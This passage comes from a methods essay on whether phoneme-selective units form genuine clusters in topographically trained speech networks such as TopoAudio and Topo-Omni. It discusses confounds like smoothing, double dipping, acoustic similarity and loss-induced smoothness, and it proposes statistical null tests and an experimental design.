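Smoothness rose from about zero to 0.62, while no accuracy score changed by more than 1.4 points. A network can therefore have a strongly ordered layout and still recognise spoken words about as well as an ordinary one. The ordinary network's smoothness would be expected to be near zero because its filters are numbered arbitrarily, so the score doesn't mean that their preferences are unrelated.

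A stronger similarity loss might have given Krug and Stober's 2019 network smoother phoneme maps. At τ = 5, TopoAudio's maps were only slightly smoother than chance, and Krug and Stober's loss may have been similarly weak. Both teams' losses used the weights of filters within about three positions of each other, but Krug and Stober described a single version of their network and did not report how strongly they weighted the loss. The networks and the maps differ too much to be sure.

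Smooth phoneme maps would be unsurprising in the strongest TopoAudio model, since filters with nearly the same weights tend to respond alike. Counting each phoneme's patches would be more informative, as would testing whether /s/ and /z/ share a patch because both are fricatives.

Al-Tahan and colleagues also looked for groups by playing the network 165 two-second natural sounds and using a statistical method to break down one layer's responses into a small number of components. Each component is a pattern of responses to the sounds, with a weight for every unit. The team then matched these components with ones that other researchers had found in recordings from electrodes on the human brain. Two of the brain components respond most strongly to speech, one to music and one to song.

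The model with τ = 5 reproduced the speech and music preferences more cleanly than the ordinary model did. Neither model reproduced the song component well. In the topographic model, units with large weights for a component formed more continuous areas on the grid. The stronger loss also reduced the number of components needed to explain 80% of the variation, from 26 in the ordinary model to 20 at τ = 25.

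The mildest version, with a smoothness of 0.16, generally matched the brain components best, so more smoothness did not always mean a closer match. The components provide little information about phonemes, because each speech clip contains many phonemes and a component that prefers speech to music could come from units that respond to every phoneme equally.

### Speech and voice regions in Topo-Omni

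AlKhamissi and colleagues went further in 2026 and put all the layers of a large model on one surface. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model that takes in video, sound and text, and called their version Topo-Omni. Its spatial loss compares responses directly:

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between response similarity and closeness)

At each training step, the software calculates the correlation over pairs of units within 100 small neighbourhoods. The loss is 0 if similarity rises perfectly with closeness and 1 if it falls perfectly. The full training objective adds 20 times this loss to a term that keeps the model's answers close to those of the original. Training used 4,364 videos.

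After each layer, a trainable matrix mixes that layer's responses to produce the values on the surface, and a second matrix converts them back for the next layer. The mixing matrix hardly changes the responses at first, but training can alter it to reduce the spatial loss. Each position on the surface can therefore represent a combination of many original units. A group of such combinations is not a group of the original units, as with the rotated layers in the discussion of probes.

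The surface developed regions for speech and voices. Comparing spoken non-words with acoustically similar "quilted" speech revealed a speech region in the part of the model that processes sound. The voice test revealed a region there too, and another in the part that processes language. The paper's main text says this test contrasted speech with laughs, sighs and coughs, but the appendix says it counted laughs and cries as voices and contrasted voices with sounds such as wind, vehicles and music. If the appendix is right, the voice region need not be specific to speech.

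The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same data without the spatial loss. This copy had about as many selective units, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered. Island Moran's I, which measures how smoothly selectivity varies inside each patch, was higher in Topo-Omni for every category. For voices, the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply 79 patches in Topo-Omni and 418 in the copy.

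Both maps were smoothed to imitate a brain scan, and the team attributes most of the ordinary copy's small patches to this smoothing. Smoothing alone can't explain the difference between the models, because both were smoothed the same way. The difference shows that the spatial loss created the layout, but the ordinary copy may still have groups of units with similar profiles, since these would look just as scattered if its units were in an arbitrary order.

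AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the voice patches with those in brain scans of 218 people and found no significant difference in island Moran's I, although that score does not account for the location or number of patches.

### Why speech regions need not contain phoneme regions

Topo-Omni's training depended little on which phonemes units responded to, because the software averaged responses over two-second windows before comparing them. Suppose half of the audio is speech and half is music. One unit's response is 1 during /s/ and 0 otherwise, another's is 1 during /b/ and 0 otherwise, and each phoneme takes up 10% of every speech window. Both units then average 0.1 in each speech window and 0 in each music window, so their correlation across windows is 1. Their correlation across individual frames is about −0.05, because they are never active together.

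The spatial loss would score these two units as perfectly similar and encourage placing them side by side. Real speech windows contain different amounts of each phoneme, which would lower the correlation, but the difference between speech and other sounds would probably still dominate. This could produce a large speech region in which units for different phonemes are thoroughly mixed. Designers could compare responses over much shorter windows to encourage phoneme regions without using labels.

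Researchers could still test the finished model with phonemes. AlKhamissi and colleagues released its weights and code, and the surface has a separate set of values for each short stretch of audio before the software averages them. Researchers could play the model labelled recordings, map its response to each phoneme and count the patches inside the speech region. TopoAudio would be a useful comparison because its loss acts on weights and doesn't average responses over time.

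Removing a region can show whether the model needs it. When the Topo-Omni team suppressed the most face-selective units, the model lost almost all ability to identify faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects. The team reported no equivalent experiment for speech. Even for faces, the result concerns the units' function more than their position. The researchers note that similar ablations are possible in models without a spatial layout, where the selective units are scattered.

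### Is phonetic tuning grouped in the brain?

The main argument for trained layouts comes from the brain, where nearby neurons often respond to similar things. One theory is that this arrangement keeps connections short. If the same holds for phonemes, neurons with similar phonetic preferences should be close together.

The recordings that Mesgarani, Cheung and colleagues made in 2014 are only indirect evidence on this question. An electrode on the surface of the brain picks up the combined activity of many neurons. If neurons selective for different phonemes were evenly mixed beneath it, their selectivity would largely cancel out. An electrode that responds clearly more to stops than to other phonemes therefore suggests some local grouping by manner of articulation. It doesn't show whether neighboring electrodes also respond most to stops, so a selectivity profile for each electrode doesn't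 by itself show how selectivity is arranged across the brain's surface.

Finer recordings are now available, but they come from people speaking rather than listening. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis, as they tried to say about 20,000 sentences. Eight arrays, each 3.2 millimetres square with 64 electrodes, recorded from the motor cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, an area traditionally linked to language production.

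The researchers found information about phonemes, syllables and words together in most patches of cortex, although they had expected different levels of language to occupy different patches. In each array, they listed the ten electrodes whose activity they could best predict from phonemes, then did the same for syllables and words. On average, 9.3 electrodes were on all three lists. Three lists of ten drawn at random from 64 electrodes would share about 0.24 on average.

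Signal quality may explain part of that overlap, because an electrode that picks up a strong signal from nearby neurons will tend to do well on every list. Phonemes, syllables and words also occur together, so activity related to one can help predict another. The overlap is strong evidence against separate patches for the three levels, but weaker evidence that the same neurons represent all of them.

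There was some grouping on a larger scale. Many more electrodes in the motor cortex carried information about speech than in the inferior frontal gyrus. Some electrodes also responded more to particular phonemes than to other events.

None of these comparisons tests whether neurons for /p/ are closer to neurons for /b/ than to neurons for /s/. An array could be a mosaic of phonemes, syllables and words and still have an orderly arrangement of phonemes within it. To find out, researchers could calculate each electrode's selectivity profile for the 39 phonemes in the data and test whether nearby electrodes have more similar profiles than distant ones. They would need to allow for any electrical activity that neighbouring electrodes both pick up.

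## What can make units look clustered when phonemes are not the cause?

Units that respond to /s/ can look clustered on a map for reasons unrelated to phonemes. Researchers may have blurred the map, chosen the units with the same recordings they used for the test, or mistaken a response to any high-frequency noise for a response to /s/. Simple checks catch most of these errors. The hardest case is a network trained to make neighbouring units similar, because its map of /s/ will be smooth whether or not phonemes influenced how the units were arranged.

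### Smoothing turns noise into patches

Krug and Stober averaged their phoneme maps over 3 by 3 windows to make them easier to read. Suppose the 256 filters on one of their 16 by 16 grids had responses to /s/ that were pure noise, with no relation between neighbours. Each smoothed value is the average of nine independent values, and overlapping windows share some of the nine. If every original value has variance v, then

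correlation = (shared values × v/81) / (9 × v/81) = shared values / 9

| Position of the two windows | Shared values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 6 | 0.67 |
| Diagonal neighbours | 4 | 0.44 |
| Two steps apart in the same row | 3 | 0.33 |
| Three or more steps apart | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing raises the Moran's I of this noise from about zero to about 0.65 when only filters that share an edge count as neighbours. It also produces blobs a few filters wide that look like regions of phoneme-responsive units.

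Imitating a brain scan has the same effect. The usual method is a Gaussian filter, a weighted average in which the nearest units count most. For noise, the correlation between two smoothed units is approximately

r = 2^(−2d²/F²)

where d is the distance between the units and F is the filter's width at half its height. Rathi and colleagues used a filter two units wide, which gives 0.71 for units side by side and 0.50 for diagonal neighbours. Averaging these gives an expected Moran's I of about 0.60 for pure noise. Their model without spatial pressure also scored 0.60 after smoothing, so the filter alone is enough to explain that score.

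AlKhamissi and colleagues set the unselective units on their maps to zero and then applied a smoothing filter 4 millimetres wide. If neighbouring units are 1 millimetre apart, this filter turns one isolated unit into a spot where 13 units have at least half the peak value. Smoothing nearly always raises a clustering score, so researchers should use the unsmoothed map to decide whether a cluster exists.

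### Testing units on the recordings that selected them

Suppose none of a layer's 2,048 units prefers /p/, and a researcher calculates d′ for each unit from 50 examples of /p/ and 50 of other phonemes. By chance, the values will vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(2/50), or 0.2. The top 1% of units will have an average d′ of about 0.53, which looks like a moderate preference. On new recordings, the same units will have an average d′ of about zero.

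Statisticians call this circular analysis or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with neurons. Researchers find no overall change in firing after a manipulation, so they split the neurons by how active they were before it. The neurons that were less active at first now show an increase. But some of them were quiet at first only by chance, so their activity would probably have risen without the manipulation.

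In an ordinary network, circular selection exaggerates the units' preferences but doesn't make the selected units cluster. In a network with a trained layout it can do both, because neighbouring units that respond alike are also skewed in the same way by chance features of the examples. If most of the 50 examples of /p/ happen to come from women, a patch of units that prefer women's voices will appear selective for /p/.

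Searching a map for its strongest region is another form of selection. Krug and Stober found the 3 by 3 region with the highest value on each smoothed phoneme map, but even a map of noise has such a region. On a 16 by 16 grid of smoothed noise, the highest value is typically more than two standard deviations above the average.

The remedy is to choose the units, the threshold and the patch borders with one set of speakers, then repeat the measurements with another. AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly used the odd- or even-numbered runs of an experiment to find a region and the remaining runs to measure its responses. A phoneme study should also check that the patch reappears in the same place.

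### When similar sounds activate the same units

Both /s/ and /z/ have a lot of energy at high frequencies, so a unit that responds to any high-frequency sound will respond to both, even if it doesn't distinguish between phonemes or between speech and a hissing kettle. Untrained networks also contain such units, which is one reason probes can identify phonemes from them.

Units can also form patches because they respond to similar frequencies. AlKhamissi and colleagues played Topo-Omni pure tones between 100 and 7,000 hertz and recorded which frequency each unit responded to most. In the part of the model that processes sound, neighbouring units tended to respond most to similar frequencies, although the map had no single gradient from low to high. An /s/ would probably activate the high-frequency patches, and a researcher who mapped only phonemes could mistake them for /s/ patches.

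Such confounds can be hard to identify. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) shows this by testing TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain scans from video, sound and text. Human visual cortex has an orderly map of distance from the centre of view, which researchers measure by showing people rings of different sizes. TRIBE v2 averages its video features over space, which should remove information about position.

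With the standard rings, the model's predicted map did not match the human one (correlation −0.13). When Strawa changed the size range of the rings or held their area constant, the correlation rose to between 0.44 and 0.76. But the model showed no sign of distinguishing left from right in any test. Strawa therefore attributes the apparent map to overall image properties that changed with the rings. Holding the area constant ruled out area as the only cause, but ring width and the size of the pattern's checks remained possible causes.

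The same applies to phonemes. Playing every phoneme equally loudly rules out loudness but leaves differences in frequency and duration. To account for several acoustic properties at once, researchers can adapt a measure that Chrupała and colleagues used to check whether a network's responses to spoken captions reflected phonemes or just the similarity of the images:

partial R² = (error with acoustics − error with acoustics and phonemes) / error with acoustics

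The researcher predicts a unit's responses from acoustic measurements, such as the energy in each frequency band, then predicts them again with phoneme labels added. If the squared error falls from 10 to 8, the phoneme labels account for 20% of the variation that acoustics left unexplained. A map of this percentage shows where units respond to phonemes beyond what the measured acoustics predict.

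Correcting for acoustics can remove too little or too much. A simple formula may miss acoustic patterns, such as a brief silence followed by a burst, and their effects will then be attributed to the phoneme labels. But phonemes differ acoustically, so a very flexible acoustic model could also remove genuine phoneme selectivity. A useful second test is to feed noise with the same spectrum as /s/ into the network. A unit that responds equally to the noise and to /s/ is probably not specific to the phoneme.

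### Ten frames of one /s/ are not ten observations

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 frames of /s/. They come from 1,000 spoken examples of 10 frames each, and the responses to frames from the same example have a correlation of 0.8. The number of independent observations is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number per example, and ρ the correlation between them. This gives 10,000 / 8.2, or about 1,220. If the 1,000 examples come from only 10 speakers, with a correlation of 0.1 between examples from the same speaker, the same formula gives 1,000 / 10.9, or about 92. A t-test that treats every frame as independent would then produce a value about nine times too large.

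Shared words cause a similar problem. All of TIMIT's speakers read the same two sentences, which make up a fifth of its recordings. A unit might seem to prefer a vowel when it actually responds to that vowel only after one particular consonant. Holding out speakers doesn't reveal this if the new speakers say the same words, so researchers should hold out words too.

Two pairs of sounds aren't independent if they share a sound, just as two pairs of units aren't independent if they share a unit. Chrupała and colleagues avoided this by using each sound in only one pair. That gives fewer comparisons, but a significance test can treat them as independent if the sounds are independent.

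Label errors can make units look more alike than they are. Suppose one unit responds only to /s/ and another only to /t/, and every /t/ in the recordings follows an /s/. If the alignment places the boundary one frame too early, the last frame of each /s/ gets the label /t/. With five frames per /t/ label, the /s/ unit's average response to /t/ becomes a fifth of its response to /s/, and the cosine similarity of the two units rises from 0 to 0.20. The units would seem related only because their phonemes occur next to each other. Using only the middle frames of each phoneme reduces this error, and repeating the analysis with the labels shifted by a frame or two shows whether the clustering depends on where the boundaries are placed.

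### Dead and duplicate units

A dead unit gives the same response, often zero, to every sound. Dead units all have the same profile, so a clustering algorithm will put them in one very tight group.

Dead units can also raise Moran's I. Suppose the left half of a 4 by 4 grid is dead and has a selectivity of 0, while four units in the right half have a selectivity of 1 and the other four have 3. If the eight live units are arranged at random, Moran's I for the whole grid averages 0.40, counting only neighbours that share an edge. For the live units alone, it averages −0.14, which is what chance predicts for eight units. A test that shuffles positions across the whole grid would therefore suggest clustering, even though the live units are in random order. Removing the dead units before calculating the score avoids this problem.

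A spatial loss may change how many elements are inactive. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained image classifiers with and without a loss that makes neighbouring units' weights similar. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to one layer of each classifier. The share of autoencoder features that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8% with the strongest loss. This result is a reason to count dead units separately in each network, although autoencoder features are not units of the classifier.

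Duplicate units also cause false groups. If a layer has 100 units with unrelated profiles and 19 exact copies of one of them, the copies and the original form a group of 20 with perfect silhouette scores. Researchers can distinguish duplicates from units that share only a phoneme preference by comparing the units' responses to all sounds, including music and traffic. Units that respond almost identically to everything should count as one.

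### When training makes every map smooth

All of these checks could succeed in a network with a trained layout, and an /s/ patch might still say little about phonemes. The reason is that a strong smoothness loss makes neighbouring units respond alike to every sound. Let r(i, k) be the average response of unit i to sounds of type k. Any map that compares types of sound gives unit i the value

x(i) = Σₖ c(k)·r(i, k)

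where the weights c(k) define the comparison, for example +1 for /s/ and −1/39 for each of the 39 other labels. The difference between two units i and j is

x(i) − x(j) = Σₖ c(k)·[r(i, k) − r(j, k)]

If neighbours respond nearly alike to every type of sound, all the terms in square brackets are small, and the map is smooth for any choice of weights. The weights could compare men with women, or recordings with odd file numbers with those with even ones.

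*Beyond topography* (2025) found this kind of general smoothness in image networks. The study calculated Moran's I for the units' responses to each image and averaged the results. Ordinary networks scored about zero, while networks trained with a loss that made neighbouring units' weights similar showed substantial smoothness, even at the lowest of three loss strengths. The images were not chosen from a meaningful category, so the smoothness did not depend on one.

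In the same study, a loss on responses produced an alternating pattern of correlated and uncorrelated units instead of smooth patches. Krug and Stober had suggested comparing the filters' activations to improve their phoneme maps, but this result shows that such a loss doesn't guarantee patches.

Shuffling the units' positions cannot separate phoneme clustering from general smoothness. Shuffling destroys the smoothness of every map, so the map of /s/ will look more clustered than its shuffled versions, and so will a map comparing responses to odd- and even-numbered files. The test shows that neighbouring units are similar, which was already known because the researchers trained the network to make them similar.

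Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes the same mistake in brain research. Researchers present a known property of the brain as a new discovery because they compare their data with a model that lacks it. He estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade, and recommends testing new claims against benchmark models that already include what is known. For phoneme maps, the benchmark has to include the smoothness produced by the loss and the acoustic similarity of the phonemes.

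### Null maps that keep the smoothness

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they compare brain maps, because two smooth maps can resemble each other by chance. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* that smooth maps contain fewer independent data points than positions.

The correlation between two unrelated maps of 256 independent values varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06. If both maps are noise smoothed over 3 by 3 windows, the standard deviation rises to about 0.13, the same as for maps with only 57 independent values. A correlation of 0.2 would be more than three standard deviations from zero for the unsmoothed maps, but only about 1.5 for the smoothed ones.

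To find out how large a correlation arises by chance, researchers create surrogate maps that are as smooth as the original but have their patches elsewhere. There are three main ways to do this:

- **Move the whole map.** The spin test projects a brain map onto a sphere and rotates it. On a square grid, researchers can slide the map sideways or up and down, so that units leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. A 16 by 16 grid allows 255 such moves, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/256, or 0.004.
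- **Shuffle the map and smooth it again.** *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* describes a method that shuffles the values, smooths them, and adds a small amount of noise. It adjusts the amounts of smoothed data and noise until differences between positions grow with distance as they do in the original map.
- **Rearrange the map's waves.** Koussis and colleagues break a map down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and randomly rotate those of similar wavelength. On a square grid, shifting each wave by a random amount would have a similar effect.

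Surrogate maps that don't match the original closely enough produce false positives. Koussis and colleagues cite evidence that for very smooth maps, the spin test and a method that smooths shuffled maps can produce 2 to 10 times as many false positives as they should. A test with an intended false positive rate of 5% would then have a rate of 10% to 50%.

However, surrogate maps can't test whether /s/ units cluster. *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* explains that the shuffle-and-smooth method keeps a map's overall smoothness but breaks its alignment with another map. A surrogate of the /s/ map therefore has nearly the same Moran's I as the original by design. Surrogates can still test an acoustic explanation for the /s/ patch. If the /s/ map matches the map of preference for high frequencies better than 95% of its surrogates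 do, frequency probably explains at least part of the patch.

To test for phoneme clustering, researchers should keep the units in place and randomly reassign phoneme labels among spoken examples from the same speaker. They can then map the units' responses to each new group of sounds, repeating the process at least 1,000 times. Neighbouring units still respond alike, so these maps keep the smoothness that the loss produced but have no link to phonemes. If the real /s/ map has a higher Moran's I than 95% of them, it is smoother than the loss alone would typically produce for an arbitrary group of sounds.

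Strawa used both approaches to look for an orderly map of sound frequency in TRIBE v2's predictions for the auditory cortex. The preferred frequencies showed almost no gradient (a correlation of −0.07 with position), and it was not significant when tested by moving the map (p = 0.42) or by shuffling the frequency labels (p = 0.34). Strawa also found no gradient after adjusting the tones to sound equally loud.

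### Comparing phonemes with equally strong contrasts

Real differences between sounds, such as loudness or the speaker's sex, may produce smoother maps than random groups do. A smoother map for a phoneme is therefore not enough to show that phonemes are the cause. Researchers should also compare the map of /s/ with maps of acoustic and speaker contrasts, such as high against low frequencies or men against women saying the same phonemes.

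These contrasts must be equally strong, because noise lowers Moran's I. Suppose a map would score 0.6 if measured perfectly. If half of its measured variation is noise that differs randomly between units, it will score about 0.3. A weak speaker contrast could therefore look less clustered than a strong phoneme contrast even if the units are arranged equally smoothly for both.

Researchers can match the contrasts by average d′ and by how well maps from two halves of the speakers agree. If the speaker contrast is weaker, they could choose voices that differ more. If it is stronger, they could use fewer examples or more similar voices. They can then calculate

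D = Moran's I for the phoneme − average Moran's I for the matched contrasts

Suppose the map of /s/ scores 0.62, far above the score of a shuffled map, and the matched frequency and speaker maps score 0.64 and 0.60. The two matched maps average 0.62, so D is 0, and there is no evidence that phonemes are arranged more smoothly than other properties of sound.

### An experiment that combines the checks

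A convincing test would need several versions of the same speech recogniser, with each layer on a grid.

| Network | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Trained to recognise speech, no spatial loss | What the spatial loss adds |
| Trained to recognise speech, with weak or strong spatial loss | Whether the result depends on the strength of the loss |
| Untrained, with random weights | Which preferences come from the design and the sounds alone |
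| Trained only with the spatial loss, until its maps are equally smooth | What smoothness produces without a task |
| Trained to identify speakers, with the spatial loss | Whether learning to recognise speech is necessary |

An untrained network alone is not enough to show what the loss would do without phoneme learning, because its maps are not smooth. Al-Tahan and colleagues included a random network when they predicted brain responses, but reported smoothness scores only for trained networks.

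Researchers should train each version at least ten times from different starting weights, using the same sets of weights for every version. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) used this check and found that image networks with a spatial layout developed clusters for tools, scenes and faces in every training run, while ordinary convolutional networks did so in none.

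The number of runs also affects the strength of the statistical evidence. Ranka and colleagues trained three networks at each strength of their loss and tested 20 image classes in each network. When they compared the three runs, the effect of the loss had a p-value of 0.082. When they treated the 60 combinations of class and run as separate observations, the p-value fell below 0.0001, but classes tested in the same network are not independent training runs. To reach significance at the 0.05 level, the average difference between paired runs must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences with three pairs, but only about 0.72 times with ten.

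The recordings should contain the same number of examples of each phoneme, in varied words, from speakers who were not in the training data. Each example should contribute one value, taken from its middle frames. Half of the speakers would be used to find selective units and patches, and the other half to test them.

Researchers should write down the analysis before they see the results. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 (2026)* shows why. It used brain scans of people looking at pictures to compare trained and untrained networks as models of the primary visual cortex. It made the comparison in 36 ways, which differed in how they scaled the data and measured distance. The untrained network was the better model in some of them, and the trained network in others. In an analysis specified in advance, the trained network was better in every setting tested.

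For phonemes, the main result could be D averaged over all phonemes in one chosen layer, calculated from unsmoothed d′ maps that exclude dead units. This would give one number per training run. Repeating the calculation with maps of partial R² would show how much of the result acoustics can explain.

The analysis itself needs to be tested on cases where the answer is known. Before examining TRIBE v2, Strawa ran the whole procedure on two artificial models, one with a planted frequency map and one without. The procedure recovered the planted map almost perfectly and found no significant gradient in the other model. A speech study can run the same kind of test on an ordinary recogniser, because reordering its units doesn't change its output. Researchers can move the /s/ units into one corner to plant a patch, or shuffle all the units to remove any patches.

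### Does the patch matter to the network?

Finally, researchers should ablate the /s/ patch and compare the effect with that of ablating the same number of scattered units. These units should match the patch in selectivity for /s/, activity, and size of outgoing weights, rather than being chosen at random.

Ranka and colleagues' experiment shows why random units are a poor comparison. For each image class, they took the 16 units that responded most strongly and replaced their responses to one image with their responses to another. They then divided the change in the class score by the change from doing the same to 16 random units.

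| Strength of spatial loss | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

The selected units had a larger effect than random ones even without a spatial loss, when their positions were arbitrary. With the weak loss, the effect grew although the units were not measurably closer together. Even with the strong loss, they were only 6% closer than in the ordinary network, so they were at most weakly clustered. Greater compactness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase.

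How researchers switch off the units also matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed face-selective units by subtracting the difference between the average response to faces and the average response to other images, rather than setting the responses to zero or to their average. This can push the units towards the pattern for "not a face", which may do more damage than removing them. For the /s/ patch, replacing each unit's response with its average is a cleaner test.

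Removing the patch could have a larger effect than removing scattered units simply because neighbours in a smooth network are often near-copies of each other. Removing a patch eliminates a unit together with its copies, while removing scattered units leaves many copies in place. Researchers could check this by removing equally redundant groups of units that don't prefer /s/.

### Which results would count for or against clustering?

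| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| D is clearly above zero in nearly every run, with new speakers and after accounting for acoustics | Phoneme-responsive units cluster more than the loss alone would explain |
| Phoneme, acoustic and speaker maps are equally smooth | The loss made neighbours similar, with no evidence of extra clustering by phoneme |
| D falls to zero after accounting for acoustics | The units probably group by sound frequency or another acoustic property |
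| Networks not trained to recognise speech have the same D | Learning to recognise speech did not cause the clustering |
| /b/, /d/ and /g/ share one patch | The units group by phonetic feature, not by single phoneme |
| Removing the patch does no more harm than removing matched scattered units | The units may still cluster, but their position makes no measurable difference to recognition |

A D near zero is evidence against phoneme clustering only if the same analysis can detect a planted patch of realistic size. If it misses a planted patch of 20 units, for example, it could also miss a real one of the same size. Researchers should plant patches of several sizes and strengths and report the smallest that the analysis reliably finds.
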